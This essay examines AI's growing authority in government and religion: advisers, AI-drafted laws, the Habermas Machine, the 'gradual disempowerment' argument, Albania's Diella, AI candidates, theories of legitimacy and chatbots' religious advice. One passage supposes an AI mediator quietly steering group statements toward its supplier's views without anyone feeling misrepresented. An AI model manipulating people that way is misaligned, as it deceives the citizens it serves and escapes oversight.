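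A second opinion from an AI can increase a leader's control. A minister who can have an AI look for flaws in an official's memo is better informed and may overrule officials more often. She regains some authority from them, provided she doesn't accept the AI's opinion just as uncritically.

In January 2026 the US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, announced that Grok would join Google's AI on the Pentagon's network, and said that the best models would soon run on every classified and unclassified network in the department. A few months earlier, an American general in South Korea had said that he and "Chat" had become "really close lately". Many legislative staff use AI to summarise bills and prepare for debates, so a legislator may rely on AI without opening a chatbot.

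An AI's false answer can become part of the case for an official decision if nobody checks it, as happened in Britain. In the autumn of 2025, West Midlands Police advised that fans of the Israeli football club Maccabi Tel Aviv should not attend a match in Birmingham. Its evidence included an earlier match in London that had never taken place. The chief constable later admitted that the claim came from Microsoft's Copilot, and he left his post. A local safety committee had relied on the police advice when it barred the fans, and no one had caught the error, although everyone involved had the right to check. The false match was only one item in the evidence, so the committee might have barred the fans anyway.

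Civil servants mostly use AI for small tasks. In a British government trial with 20,000 of them, participants estimated that Copilot saved them 26 minutes a day on work such as drafting and summarising. A summary can still affect a decision, because a minister who reads two pages instead of eighty doesn't see what was left out.

### AI that drafts laws

In 2023 the city council of Porto Alegre in Brazil unanimously passed a law about stolen water meters. A councillor, Ramiro Rosário, later revealed that ChatGPT had written it from a short prompt. His colleagues hadn't known this, but the text was short and they could read it, so they kept more control than it first seems.

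Governments then announced or drew up larger plans. In April 2025 the United Arab Emirates said it would use AI to help write new laws and suggest changes to existing ones, and that it expected this to make lawmaking 70% faster. *ProPublica* reported in January 2026 that the US Department of Transportation planned to draft regulations with Google's Gemini. The department's top lawyer told staff he wanted rules that were "good enough".

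If AI triples the rate at which drafts arrive, a committee with the same number of members and hours can give each draft only a third of the attention. The committee could use AI to review drafts too, but a reviewer built on the drafter's model may miss the same problems. These cases don't show how often officials reject what AI proposes, which is the figure we would most need to estimate how much AI decides.

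### AI as a mediator between citizens

AI can also advise a group of citizens on what they agree about. The best-known system is the "Habermas Machine", named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, which Michael Henry Tessler, Michiel Bakker and colleagues at Google DeepMind described in *Science* in 2024. It worked in these steps:

1. Each member of a small group wrote an opinion on a question such as whether to raise the minimum wage.
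2. A language model drafted several statements that the whole group might accept.
3. A second model predicted how each member would rank the drafts, and a voting rule picked the winner.
4. The members criticised the winning statement, and the system revised it.

More than 5,000 people in Britain took part in the experiments. They preferred the AI's statement to a human mediator's 56% of the time, and groups were less divided afterward. The human mediators were ordinary participants, so professional mediators might have done better.

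Each member of a small group can judge whether the AI mediator's statement respects her opinion. But several statements might have satisfied all the members, and the mediator chose which of these they saw. A mediator that always picked the acceptable statement closest to its supplier's views could move policy toward those views without anyone feeling misrepresented.

This power grows with the size of the group. In early 2025 nearly 8,000 residents of the area around Bowling Green, Kentucky, took part in an online consultation about its future. They proposed ideas and cast more than a million votes on them, and Google's AI helped sort and summarise the results. Anyone can count the votes, which is a useful check. But an official who reads only a summary can't tell which minority's complaint it left out, and no resident could read everything to find out.

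### The argument for gradual disempowerment

So far these are separate decisions by separate people. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit and colleagues argue that such decisions could add up to a permanent loss of human influence, even if no AI ever tries to seize power and there is no single great advance in AI.

The argument about states starts from the reasons that governments serve their citizens. One is that citizens vote. Another is that a state needs people to pay taxes, staff its offices and fight its wars, and people can refuse. Rulers have often made concessions because they couldn't withstand a general strike or a mutiny. If AI does most of the work, the state can tax the companies that own the AI, automate its offices and police protests with machines. Citizens may then keep all their rights but have much less to bargain with.

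Competition makes it hard to stop AI advice from becoming control. Suppose two rival countries both use AI to plan their defence, and one requires officers to understand each plan before approving it. If the other approves plans within minutes, the careful country may feel forced to drop its rule, even if neither country wants less human control. The same pressure applies to a ministry that has to answer as fast as the lobbyists it deals with.

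The argument about culture is similar. People have always made and passed on songs, jokes, creeds and political ideas, and an idea that ruined everyone who held it tended to die out with them. If AI systems write much of what people read, choose what they see and keep them company, ideas can spread because they suit those systems or their suppliers. Culture could then change faster than people can notice which changes harm them.

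Each process makes the others worse. For example, citizens who depend on AI for political information cannot easily object when the state depends on AI for its income. Kulveit and colleagues say that prevention would take research, regulation and international co-ordination, and in the meantime each person who delegates a little more has a good reason to do so.

### Replies and later work

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises the mechanisms in this account and in a related one by the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh, observing that such accounts assume uninterrupted progress in AI while people gradually lose power. That assumption may not hold, because advanced AI needs chip factories, power stations and investors, and a society in which most people had lost their income and influence might not sustain them. Unrest or a financial crisis could slow AI down, or lead governments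 to restrict it, before the process was complete.

Oil-rich countries provide some evidence for the claim that states neglect citizens they don't need. In 2025 Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine called the AI version the "intelligence curse", after the "resource curse" that affects some of these countries. The political scientist Michael Ross found in 2001 that oil wealth was associated with less democratic government. But Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo, who studied countries over a much longer period, reported in 2011 that growing oil income did not generally make them more authoritarian. Norway was a stable democracy before it found oil and remained one.

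So income that doesn't depend on citizens is probably more dangerous where institutions are already weak. Oil is an imperfect guide, though, because an oil state still needs human soldiers and clerks, and AI could replace them as well.

Another reply is that capable AI would help people notice what was happening. An assistant loyal to a citizen can warn her that a new law weakens her position and help her organise against it. This is a good answer to the problem of ignorance but a weaker one to competition, because a country may know exactly what it is giving up and still fear falling behind a rival.

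Later work has concentrated more on jobs than on politics. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes how widespread use of AI could replace human workers and leave people unable to afford basic needs. In this scenario, the harm is an unintended result of many systems acting together. Because there would be no single AI to switch off, much of the work would be managing how society adopts AI and making sure that people still have enough to live on.

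Nobody has yet observed gradual disempowerment in the full sense. The midterm surveys and the cases involving officials show people starting to delegate to AI, which we would expect whether or not the argument is right. Better evidence would be a government that, as its AI use grew, became less responsive to its citizens than similar governments that used less AI.

### Whether leaders would treat AI like any other expert

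Governments already rely on advisers they can't fully check. Scientists, generals and economists know more than the ministers they advise, and many favour one side in politics or exaggerate the threats their own field studies. Ministers know this and discount what they say. Bad expert advice has done plenty of damage, but it hasn't ended democracy. Some AI safety researchers expect AI advisers to have a similar kind of influence.

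The comparison is reassuring about the near future. A minister who suspects her AI of bias can consult her officials, a rival company's AI or a critical backbencher. Suppliers have strong reasons to stop their systems from favouring one side on the most contested subjects, since customers and regulators would object.

But human experts have a narrower reach than AI. An epidemiologist advises a minister on epidemics. An AI can also advise her on tax and her speech to the party conference, summarise what her critics say, and do all this for her staff and opponents too. Suppose it wrongly tells her that an old colleague is disloyal. An aide's memo and a think tank's report, both written with the same model's help, seem to confirm it. She thinks she has checked the claim, but she has heard it three times from one source. In Aghion and Tirole's model, only independent information counts towards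 *E*, so her *E* is close to zero.

Distrust also gives her a reason to check the advice more, but this protects her only where she can check it. Where she can't, she has to choose between following advice she doubts and doing nothing. In the model, she follows the advice as long as she expects that to be better than doing nothing. During a banking crisis or a fast-moving war, doing nothing may be the worst option. The comparison with human experts therefore holds as long as ministers, or people who answer to them, still understand the subject well enough to find fault with the advice.

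## Whether an AI could hold political office, and by what right

An adviser has power only while someone in office takes the advice. In September 2025, Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, seemed to remove that limit by presenting an AI system as a member of his cabinet.

### Diella, Albania's AI minister

The system, named Diella after the Albanian word for sun, had started in January 2025 as a chatbot that helped people get documents from a government website. Rama now wanted it to take over public procurement, the awarding of state contracts to private firms. The BBC's *World's first AI minister will eliminate corruption, says Albania's PM* quotes his promise of "a country where public tenders are 100% free of corruption". The idea is appealing because software has no relatives to favour and can't spend a bribe.

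Diella was never legally a minister. Albania's constitution requires ministers to be mentally competent citizens aged at least 18, and the BBC called the appointment symbolic. DW's *Edi Rama wants you to trust Diella, Albania's AI minister* (2025) reports that the president's decree on the new cabinet didn't list Diella and instead made Rama responsible for setting up and running the "virtual minister". When journalists asked the president whether this violated the constitution, he avoided calling the role a ministerial post, according to Courthouse News.

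A week after the announcement, Rama used part of his time in parliament to play a video of the avatar. *Albania's AI-generated minister addresses parliament* (Semini, 2025) reports that the avatar answered critics by saying the constitution "doesn't speak of chromosomes, of flesh or blood". That is a weak defence, because a rule that ministers must be adult citizens can exclude an AI without mentioning flesh. Opposition members shouted and banged on their desks, and the speaker stopped the debate after 25 minutes. Artan Fuga, a professor of communications, told DW that the opposition had ended up debating an avatar instead of the government's programme. If he is right, the avatar helped Rama avoid a debate on that programme.

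The avatar's face and voice came from the actor Anila Bisha, who is suing for €1 million. Bisha says she agreed only to a year's use for the website assistant (Shehu, 2026, *World's first virtual minister in court in Albania*). The government rejects her claim. The avatar also wears a traditional regional costume. *Albania's AI minister*, on the political science blog The Loop, interprets this as a way of getting Albanians used to authority exercised by algorithms. A designer can borrow some of tradition's authority for an AI, even though tradition seems the hardest of Weber's grounds for obedience for an AI to claim.

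The National Agency for Information Society (AKSHI) built and runs Diella. In December 2025 a court placed the agency's director and her deputy under house arrest. IntelliNews' *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation* (2026) reports that prosecutors accuse senior officials there of rigging tenders for a criminal group and taking kickbacks, including cash hidden in wine boxes. The authorities have ordered the seizure of more than €40 million in assets. Prosecutors had charged both officials by August 2026 but had not indicted them. The suspect tenders did not include Diella's development.

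The allegations still damage the argument for Diella, even if a court later clears everyone, because an AI that cannot take a bribe may still work for people who can. The political scientist Lutfi Dervishi raised this problem in Diella's first weeks as minister, warning in Arab News' *Experts question Albania’s AI-generated minister* of manipulated data and of filters on what the system must not see. Like an honest clerk given doctored files, Diella could approve the wrong bids, and its inability to take bribes would make the result look clean.

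So far Diella has apparently had little chance to do either good or harm. *Diella's creators accused of corruption, Rama refuses to talk about Balluku's arrest*, a *New York Times* report by Jakes from January 2026, found that Diella helped citizens apply for services online, which removed some opportunities for petty bribery. It was due to start summarising bids "soon". Experts at the German Council on Foreign Relations had already credited it with making procurement decisions more efficient and impartial, which is hard to reconcile with the fact that it had not yet summarised any bids. In August the government still hadn't fully explained how Diella would oversee tenders. In November, fourteen months after the appointment, Rama told a forum in Paris that the aim was procurement run entirely by AI, as 24 Orë reports in *Inteligjenca Artificiale do të jetë ndryshim loje*.

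In a speech that Albania's Media and Information Agency published as *Forumi i Dytë i Inovacionit, zhvillimi i Inteligjencës Artificiale dhe transformimi teknologjik*, Rama said the government had begun giving AI assistance to the civil service, starting with its legal departments, and would extend it to every level. This less visible change may matter more than giving an avatar a title, because an assistant that helps lawyers draft decrees could affect far more decisions without anyone having to ask whether its use is constitutional.

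### AI candidates and party leaders

Outside Albania, most people who have put AI forward for office have stood for election themselves and promised to follow its decisions.

| Candidacy | Human on the ballot | Result |
|---|---|---|
| "AI mayor", Tama, Japan, 2018 | Michihito Matsuda | 4,013 votes, third place |
| AI Steve, Brighton Pavilion, UK, 2024 | Steve Endacott | 179 votes, last place |
| VIC, Cheyenne, Wyoming, 2024 | Victor Miller | 327 votes, out in the primary |

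Endacott, a businessman, ran for the British parliament with an AI avatar that could talk with thousands of constituents at once. The system would turn their suggestions into policies, volunteers would score the policies, and Endacott would vote accordingly in the House of Commons. The AI's role would have been closer to continuously polling constituents than to governing them.

Miller went further and wanted to be mayor of Cheyenne in name only, with VIC, short for Virtual Integrated Citizen, making the decisions. Wyoming's secretary of state objected that only a qualified voter can run for office, and a chatbot is not a qualified voter. Miller was, so he stayed on the ballot. OpenAI shut down the first version of VIC for breaking its rules on political campaigning, and Miller had to rebuild it. If he had won, OpenAI, a company in San Francisco, could have shut VIC down in the middle of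 his term without the city's consent.

A political party has more freedom than a city to choose an AI leader, because parties largely set their own rules for leadership. Denmark's Synthetic Party, which artists founded in 2022 with a chatbot as its figurehead, never collected the roughly 20,000 signatures it needed to stand for election. In Japan, the Path to Rebirth party won no seats in two elections in 2025, and its founder left. His successor, doctoral student Koki Okumura, announced that an AI would lead the party while he served as its nominal head. The AI was supposed to decide how to distribute the party's resources, but not to determine its members' politics.

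Before Colombia's congressional elections of March 2026, an avatar called Gaitana campaigned for seats reserved for indigenous people. Human candidates would take any seats it won, and they promised to follow what supporters decided online.

Another Japanese party, Team Mirai, has done much better while keeping AI out of its leadership. It uses AI to answer voters' questions and sort their suggestions, but its candidates are people who make up their own minds. The engineer Takahiro Anno founded the party in 2025, and it won a seat in the upper house that year and 11 in the lower house in February 2026. The parties differ in many other ways, so this is only a hint that voters prefer politicians who use AI to those who obey it.

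In 2025 the United Arab Emirates announced that a national AI system would join its cabinet as an advisory member from January 2026, an appointment that required no election. An advisory member has no vote, so the system would have a formal title but only the kind of influence that AI advisers can have without one.

### What the law requires

Most constitutions don't mention AI, but their ordinary rules keep it out of office. Members of the US House of Representatives must be at least 25 years old and have been citizens for seven years. A candidate for the British parliament must consent to the nomination in writing, before a witness.

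Successful candidates then have to take an oath. A British MP who votes without first swearing or affirming allegiance loses the seat. Software can recite an oath, but an oath is supposed to bind someone who would be ashamed to break it or could suffer for it.

An AI minister would also be difficult to hold liable. Voters can dismiss a corrupt human minister, and a court can fine or imprison her, but these penalties wouldn't deter a system that has no money or liberty to lose. Somebody else has to answer for what it does, and in Albania that is Rama. The lawyer Sokol Hazizaj told DW that Albanian law doesn't settle who is legally accountable for the actions of AI in general.

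Legal personhood, which Harari asked the leaders in Davos about, would not by itself entitle an AI to hold political office. Companies are legal persons, yet no company can sit in a parliament. Some American states have refused AI even legal personhood. Utah, for example, barred its government bodies from granting it in 2024.

The law also limits what an AI can do through a human stand-in. Germany's constitution says members of parliament are not bound by orders or instructions, and France's forbids binding mandates. Even without such a rule, a court would be unlikely to enforce an elected member's promise to vote as a chatbot directs. Once in office, Endacott or Miller could have ignored his AI from the first day. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, he would have had formal authority, and the AI would have had real authority only as long as he deferred to it.

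These rules prevent an AI from taking office by its own skill, but a large enough majority can change them and give it office. Amending Albania's constitution takes two-thirds of the 140 members of parliament, or 94 votes. Rama's Socialists won 83 seats in 2025, so he would have needed 11 more votes to make Diella a minister in law.

### Whether people would accept AI rulers

Survey results vary widely with the question. In 2019, researchers at IE University in Spain asked Europeans about letting an AI make important decisions about running their country, and 25% were in favour. Two years later, they asked about giving some national parliamentarians' seats to an AI with access to people's data. 51% of Europeans were in favour, including 66% in Spain and 31% in Britain. In China, 75% were in favour.

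Support probably didn't double in two years. The later question also proposed having fewer politicians, which many people would like no matter what replaced them. And it kept the remaining members of parliament in place, while people could have read the earlier question as putting an AI in charge of everything.

Experiments can separate some of these reasons. Christopher Starke and Marco Lünich (2020) had 572 people judge decisions made in the European Union by politicians alone, by an AI alone or by both together. Participants tended to regard decisions by the AI alone as illegitimate. They rated joint decisions about as legitimate as those by politicians alone, both in how they were made and in their likely results, but thought politicians alone gave citizens the most say.

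These figures may be out of date, because the systems people had in mind in 2020 were far less capable than today's. But a 2025 Pew Research Center survey points the same way. Most Americans said AI should have no role in deciding how to govern the country, while most accepted its use in searching for fraud in benefit claims. Rama's plan involves both kinds of task, since looking for signs of rigged bids is close to fraud detection but choosing the winner is a government decision.

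People who tell a survey that an AI should replace some politicians have not been governed by one. The important question is whether they would still accept its rule after it had raised their taxes or closed their local hospital, and no experiment has yet tested that.

### Raz's case for obeying whoever judges better

Acceptance doesn't settle whether an AI would have the right to rule, because people have accepted many rulers who had no such right. Rama's case for Diella was that it would do the job better than people. In *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), the philosopher Joseph Raz developed a careful theory on which doing the job better could be enough to give a ruler that right.

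Raz started from the reasons a person already has. A factory owner has good reason not to poison the river, whether or not a law forbids it, but she may not know which chemicals are dangerous. If she would avoid poisoning it more reliably by obeying a regulator than by using her own judgement, the regulator has legitimate authority over her on that matter. Raz called this the normal justification thesis. On his view, she should let the regulator's order replace her own assessment rather than weigh it as one more consideration.

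That last part sounds too strong, but a simple calculation supports it. Suppose an official faces 100 yes-or-no decisions. She would get 70 right by herself, an AI would get 90 right, and their mistakes are unrelated. Their answers then compare as follows:

| | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Official right | 63 | 7 |
| Official wrong | 27 | 3 |

They disagree 34 times, and the AI is right in 27 of those cases. If she follows the AI only when she agrees with it, she will get 70 right, exactly as if she had never consulted it. She gains the other 20 correct decisions only by obeying when she thinks it is wrong. (She could do better still by overruling it in cases where she has some special knowledge, if she can tell which those are.)

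Procurement looks like an ideal case for the test. Officials already have good reason to choose the best bid, but bribes, threats or family ties keep many from doing so. "We are a country where we are all related," Rama told the *New York Times*. A capable and incorruptible AI would help officials do what they already ought to do.

But Raz's test applies person by person and subject by subject, so it doesn't give anyone a general right to govern. Raz remarked that a government may have no authority over an expert pharmacologist on the safety of drugs. An AI might therefore have authority over most of us on taxes but over hardly anyone on how to bring up children. Raz also made an exception for matters where deciding for ourselves is more important than deciding correctly. An AI might well predict whom we would be happiest to marry, but it still wouldn't have the right to choose for us.

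Much of what governments do also requires most people to obey. A traffic rule helps a driver only if other drivers follow it too. An AI with the best possible traffic plan would fail Raz's test if drivers ignored the plan, because anyone who followed it alone would be in danger.

### Estlund's objection

David Estlund grants that some people know better than others how to govern, but denies that this gives them the right to govern. In *Democratic Authority* (2008), he replies to the expert, "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" He calls inferring authority from expertise the expert/boss fallacy. A doctor, for example, may know exactly what a patient should eat but has no right to order the patient to eat it.

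Raz's defenders can answer that the doctor lacks authority because what I eat is mainly my own business, and Raz's exception covers such matters. Pollution and taxes are different, since my mistakes there harm other people. This answer has some force, but it explains only why someone should make me pay tax, not why this particular expert should.

Estlund holds that laws backed by force need a justification that people with any reasonable point of view could accept. People who reason well still disagree about who is wise, partly because they disagree about what good government would achieve. An AI would face the same difficulty. It could show that its policy would raise incomes by 3% and close 200 village schools, but people who cared more about the villages than about incomes would not have to accept that this made it a better ruler.

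Estlund does allow one way an AI could gain authority. Suppose a plane has crashed and a flight attendant starts giving orders to help the injured. Estlund argues that a passenger who refuses to accept her authority is still under it, because refusing would be wrong. If an AI were plainly the only one able to co-ordinate the response to an epidemic, citizens might have a similar duty to follow it. But the attendant's authority covers only the emergency and ends when the ambulances arrive, and an AI's authority would presumably be limited in the same way.

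### Equal standing

A further argument for democracy doesn't depend on anyone's competence. Thomas Christiano and Niko Kolodny, among others, hold that an equal vote matters because it lets people live under common rules without placing some above the rest. The losers of an election can think the result foolish and still know that their votes counted as much as the winners'.

Kolodny's argument is about being inferior to another person, so it may not apply to an AI, which may not be a person. If an AI governed everyone and nobody controlled it, citizens would be equal because none of them would have any say. They might see it as an impersonal force, like the weather, and not feel humiliated by it.

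That defence fails for any AI we know of, because each has a supplier. If AKSHI's staff can change the criteria Diella uses to assess bids, then a bidder who loses is subject to AKSHI's staff. An AI that no one could reconfigure would avoid this objection, but no one could correct it either.

Even then, Christiano's version of the argument would apply. He thinks people must be able to see that their society treats them as equals. A farmer whose land the AI took for a reservoir would want to know that it had given her interests the same weight as a city-dweller's. A vote gives her some assurance of this even if she understands nothing about reservoirs. Without a vote, she would need an explanation she could check.

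In *Against Democracy* (2016), Jason Brennan argues that democracy can itself be unfair. He compares voters to jurors. If a jury convicted a man without listening to the evidence, we would think it had wronged him, and Brennan argues that an ignorant electorate wrongs the people it governs in the same way. If AI government would prevent thousands of deaths a year, the people who would die under human government have a serious complaint. Equal standing is valuable, but its defenders have to say how many of those deaths they would accept to preserve it.

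### Danaher's threat of algocracy

In *The Threat of Algocracy* (2016), John Danaher applied Estlund's worry about rule by experts to government by algorithm, which he called algocracy. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Public decisions are legitimate only if people can take part in making them and can understand the grounds for them.
2. Algorithms will often make better decisions than people, so governments will rely on them more and more.
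3. The grounds for the algorithms' decisions will often be too complex for people to follow.
4. So public decisions will lose legitimacy as they improve.

Danaher considered two solutions. Governments could resist by keeping algorithms out of public decisions, but they would lose the benefits and still face pressure to use algorithms. Or they could accommodate the algorithms by having people review the results or by improving people's own abilities. He doubted this would work either, because reviewers can't usefully check what they don't understand.

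The algorithms Danaher had in mind produced a score or ranking without reasons, while today's models will explain any decision at whatever length and level a person likes. This weakens his third premise only partly, because a fluent explanation may not describe what produced the decision, and in the British persuasion experiments listeners hardly noticed when claims were false. A minister's stated reasons may not be her real ones either, but officials leak information, rivals investigate, and a committee can question the people who were present.

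In *A Shallow Defence of a Technocracy of Artificial Intelligence* (2020), Henrik Skaug Sætra argues that such objections don't defeat a limited form of AI government if people set society's direction and basic goals, and keep means of control and a backup. But such goals usually leave much undecided. An AI told to cut unemployment without much inflation would have to decide how much inflation was too much and whose jobs to save first. People would have to keep answering such questions, so they would be doing much of the governing themselves.

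In *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation* (2024), Seth Lazar argues that whoever holds power over a community must enable its reasonably competent members to determine that the power is being used legitimately. On this view, even a fair AI could hold office legitimately only if citizens were in a position to know that it was fair.

### If the AI really is better

Suppose an AI makes better decisions than any human government, by standards that nearly everyone shares. Complaints about its errors and biases then become much weaker, since human governments would have more of both. The complaint that it lacks empathy also no longer applies, at least to the extent that empathy matters for its results.

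Estlund's objection still stands, because he granted superior knowledge from the start. Lazar's requirement does too, because the AI could be better without citizens having any way to know it. The argument from equal standing holds against the supplier as long as there is one. It is weaker against an AI that nobody controls, and I think it then has to rely on Christiano's point about what people can see.

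An election could answer Estlund's objection. If citizens voted an AI into office for four years and could vote it out again, its right to govern would come from their votes, not its skill. The law would have to change first, but the democratic argument allows for an elected AI. It doesn't allow for a permanent appointment, because today's voters can't give away the future votes of people who are now children.

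Citizens would also have to be able to vote the AI out in practice. After twenty years of AI government, a country might have no officials left who knew how to set a budget or run a power grid. Its citizens would keep their formal authority over the AI, but they could remove it only by accepting blackouts and unpaid pensions.

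## AI as interpreter of scripture and moral adviser

Constitutions keep AI out of political office, but it can often give religious advice without holding any office. A woman who wonders whether she may break a promise to her dying father can ask a priest, a rabbi, a well-read aunt or a chatbot, and whoever she listens to affects how she practises her faith.

The authority AI could gain this way depends on why believers listen to their teachers. AI can offer knowledge of texts and good counsel, but those abilities alone can't get it ordained or give it a place in a line of teachers going back centuries.

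### What learning gives a religious teacher

Traditions differ in how much they let learning count. Each one contains several views, so this table simplifies:

| Tradition | What learning and good counsel give | What else authority usually requires |
|---|---|---|
| Rabbinic Judaism | The ability to rule on questions of Jewish law | Other rabbis or a community who accept the rulings |
| Sunni Islam | The ability to give a fatwa, a legal opinion that does not bind like a court's judgment | Recognised training and good character, and in some countries a state appointment |
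| Protestant churches | Much of a preacher's standing | Ordination, or a congregation's invitation |
| Catholic Church | Respect as a theologian or adviser | For official teaching, the office of bishop, in union with the pope |
| Hindu and Buddhist lineages | The ability to explain texts and practices | Often a teacher's own spiritual attainment, and recognition by an earlier teacher |

A story in the Talmud shows that being right may count for little. Rabbi Eliezer disagreed with his colleagues about whether a certain oven could become ritually impure. When his arguments failed to persuade them, he called on several miracles, and a voice from heaven declared that he was right. Rabbi Joshua replied that the Torah "is not in heaven", and the majority's ruling stood. An AI that out-argued every living rabbi would be in Eliezer's position, and the majority could still overrule it.

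Twelver Shia Islam comes closer to giving authority to the best scholar. It expects ordinary believers to follow a senior jurist's rulings, and many jurists say believers should choose the most learned one. An AI might soon be the most learned, but the jurist must also be a man of upright character.

Protestant preaching looks the most open to competition from AI, because Protestants hold that believers can read the Bible for themselves. If a church member finds that a chatbot explains Paul's letters better than her minister does, she has few doctrinal reasons to prefer the minister.

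Catholic teaching seems better protected, since learning alone doesn't make anyone a bishop. But someone still has to explain the teaching to ordinary Catholics. A couple who ask a chatbot what the Church says about IVF will get the chatbot's version, and most couples won't compare it with the Catechism. In practice, the chatbot then shares some of the bishops' authority, although only the bishops hold it formally.

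Hindu and Buddhist teachers can object that explaining isn't the main part of their work. The Hindu monk Swami Sarvapriyananda thinks AI may help with information, training and insight but "can't actually transmit spirituality" (quoted in Anis, 2026, *They look like religious teachers. But they’re AI — and millions are listening*).

### Who asks AI for spiritual advice

About 1 in 10 American adults, and 1 in 5 of those under 30, use chatbots for emotional support or advice, according to Pew figures from June cited in Shipley's *The Guru in Your Pocket* (2026). Most of these conversations may have nothing to do with religion, but Shipley, a scholar of religion, points out that spiritual advisers, religious communities and therapists traditionally helped people interpret their lives.

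People have reasons to prefer AI that have little to do with how much it knows. In *Emotional Support with Conversational AI*, Huang, Stodolska and Sultana (2026) studied Reddit discussions and found that users valued chatbots for being always available, anonymous and non-judgemental. A parishioner who has had an affair may care most about those qualities, especially if her priest knows her husband. Some users treated AI as a logical authority that could judge between doctrines, while others warned against doing so. Reddit users aren't typical believers, so the study can't show how common either view is among believers.

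AI-generated religious teachers have also found an audience on social media. Dazed's *Can AI gurus answer our most burning spiritual questions?* (2026) describes fake monks and a glamorous Jesus used to make money from people's search for meaning. According to the headline of Anis's article, such teachers have an audience of millions. That figure doesn't show how many viewers know the teachers are artificial or follow their advice.

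ABC News' *Need spiritual guidance?* (2026) reports that human gurus have begun to launch their own chatbots. These may well have more influence than the fake monks, because a guru's followers already trust him. But the chatbot's authority depends on the guru's endorsement, which he can withdraw.

### Whether religious people defer more to chatbots

We might expect devout people to keep chatbots out of moral questions. Zheng, Law and colleagues (2026), in *In God We Trust, In AI We Ask*, found the opposite in two surveys of American adults. The team, which includes the psychologists Liane Young and David DeSteno, surveyed 348 people in March 2025 and 347 others that September. It asked how often they sought moral advice from an AI chatbot, from never to at least once a day, and compared the answers with two measures of religiosity:

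| Correlation with seeking moral advice from AI | March | September |
|---|---|---|
| How religious people considered themselves | 0.21 | 0.27 |
| How often they prayed and attended services | 0.31 | 0.33 |

These correlations are modest, with religious practice accounting for at most about 11% of the variation in how often people asked. But the pattern remained after the team controlled for age, education, income and politics.

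The main reason seems to be that religious people seek moral advice more often in general. The team measured this habit across 13 sources that were neither religious nor AI. In its statistical models, the habit accounted for about 70% of the link between religious practice and asking AI for moral advice in the first survey, and about 45% in the second. Seeing chatbots as trusted moral authorities accounted for a little over a fifth in both surveys.

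The surveys' evidence that religious people consult chatbots more is stronger than their evidence that religious people grant chatbots more authority. In September, religious practice no longer clearly predicted belief in AI's moral authority once the team controlled for people's backgrounds. Surveys like these also can't show that religion makes people consult chatbots.

Zheng and colleagues think believers use chatbots alongside their other advisers. That should limit deference to chatbots, because believers can compare a chatbot's answer with a pastor's or a relative's. But they may follow its advice without much convincing. *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification* (2025) found that the chatbot's advice influenced people's judgements even when it gave no reasons. The paper attributes this to the difficulty of the moral dilemma rather than to the chatbot's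 skill at arguing. Arendt held that authority does not rely on argument, so in her terms, advice that works without reasons is closer to authority than advice that persuades by argument.

### What chatbots say about changing religion

In *When AI Takes Sides on Questions of Faith*, Israelsen, Carty and colleagues (2026) sent 20 AI models a message in which a lifelong member of one religion felt drawn to another and asked for the model's thoughts. They tested every switch between 14 groups, including atheists and agnostics, in both directions, which made 182 switches and 3,640 answers.

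Another AI model rated each answer from 1 (strongly discouraging the switch) to 7 (strongly encouraging it). On a sample of 28 answers, its ratings were within one point of the consensus of six human raters 88% of the time.

No model campaigned for a change of religion, but every model treated some religions differently from others. On average, they favoured joining Catholicism, the Bahá'í Faith and Sikhism over leaving them, and favoured leaving atheism, agnosticism and the Jehovah's Witnesses over joining them. The odds that a model encouraged someone to leave were 58% higher for the Jehovah's Witnesses and 103% higher for atheism than for Catholicism.

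The averages don't show how much the models disagreed. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro favoured Buddhism, for example, while GPT 5.4 and Grok 4.20 disfavoured it. Anthropic's models tended to discourage switching in general, while the others tended to encourage it. Since models with broadly similar training data gave such different advice, Israelsen and colleagues suspect that much of the difference comes from how suppliers train them afterwards.

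Unequal treatment of religions can be fair. When a Jewish user felt drawn to the Jehovah's Witnesses, Claude warned of the psychological costs that former members report. A Witness might call that prejudice, but a worried friend might give the same warning. Some religions also don't seek converts, so a model that urges caution about joining them may be describing them accurately. The study didn't measure whether the answers changed what people did.

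### The secular default

Most believers who ask a chatbot for help aren't thinking of changing religion. They want to know what to do about a marriage, a debt or a dead parent. Axios' *AI stumbles on questions of faith* (2026) reports on research by a group of American universities, most of them religious, that compared what people expected in answers to such questions with what they got. The survey covered 1,125 US adults:

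| Subject | Religion expected in the answer | Religion mentioned by AI |
|---|---|---|
| Grief and loss | 59% | 16% |
| Family, parenting and forgiveness | 55% | 10% |
| Ethics, such as lying to friends | 45% | 5% |

The computer scientist David Wingate, one of the researchers, said the models suggested talking to parents, teachers, friends and therapists, but not to "a pastor, a rabbi, an imam, or a spiritual leader". An assistant that never mentions religion isn't neutral about where people should look for help, though adding religion to every answer would annoy people who don't want it.

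*FaithfulBench* (Kadous, Olsen and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models' advice agreed with the user's religion. It used 555 dilemmas written for seven religious traditions and, for comparison, secular philosophy. Each dilemma had a standard for judging the advice, taken from texts that the tradition respects, such as the Catechism for Catholics. Five models answered under three conditions: with no information about the user's faith, with one line stating that the user practised it, and with both that line and a short guide to the tradition.

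After the first answer, the user pushed back and asked for the answer he or she wanted. Two AI judges then scored the conversation from −1, for advice against the user's tradition, to +1, for advice that a wise member of it would endorse. These are the average scores after the pushback:

| Model | Faith unknown | Faith named | Guide supplied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.51 | 0.82 | 0.95 |
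| Inkling | 0.48 | 0.79 | 0.95 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.35 | 0.69 | 0.88 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 0.09 | 0.54 | 0.91 |
| Qwen3-235B | −0.42 | −0.12 | 0.37 |

Most of the models could evidently give advice that suited the tradition, but often didn't when nobody told them which one applied. Without that information, their advice was least suitable for traditions with many binding rules. The average score was −0.03 for Catholicism and Sunni Islam, compared with 0.45 for Buddhism, Taoism and secular philosophy.

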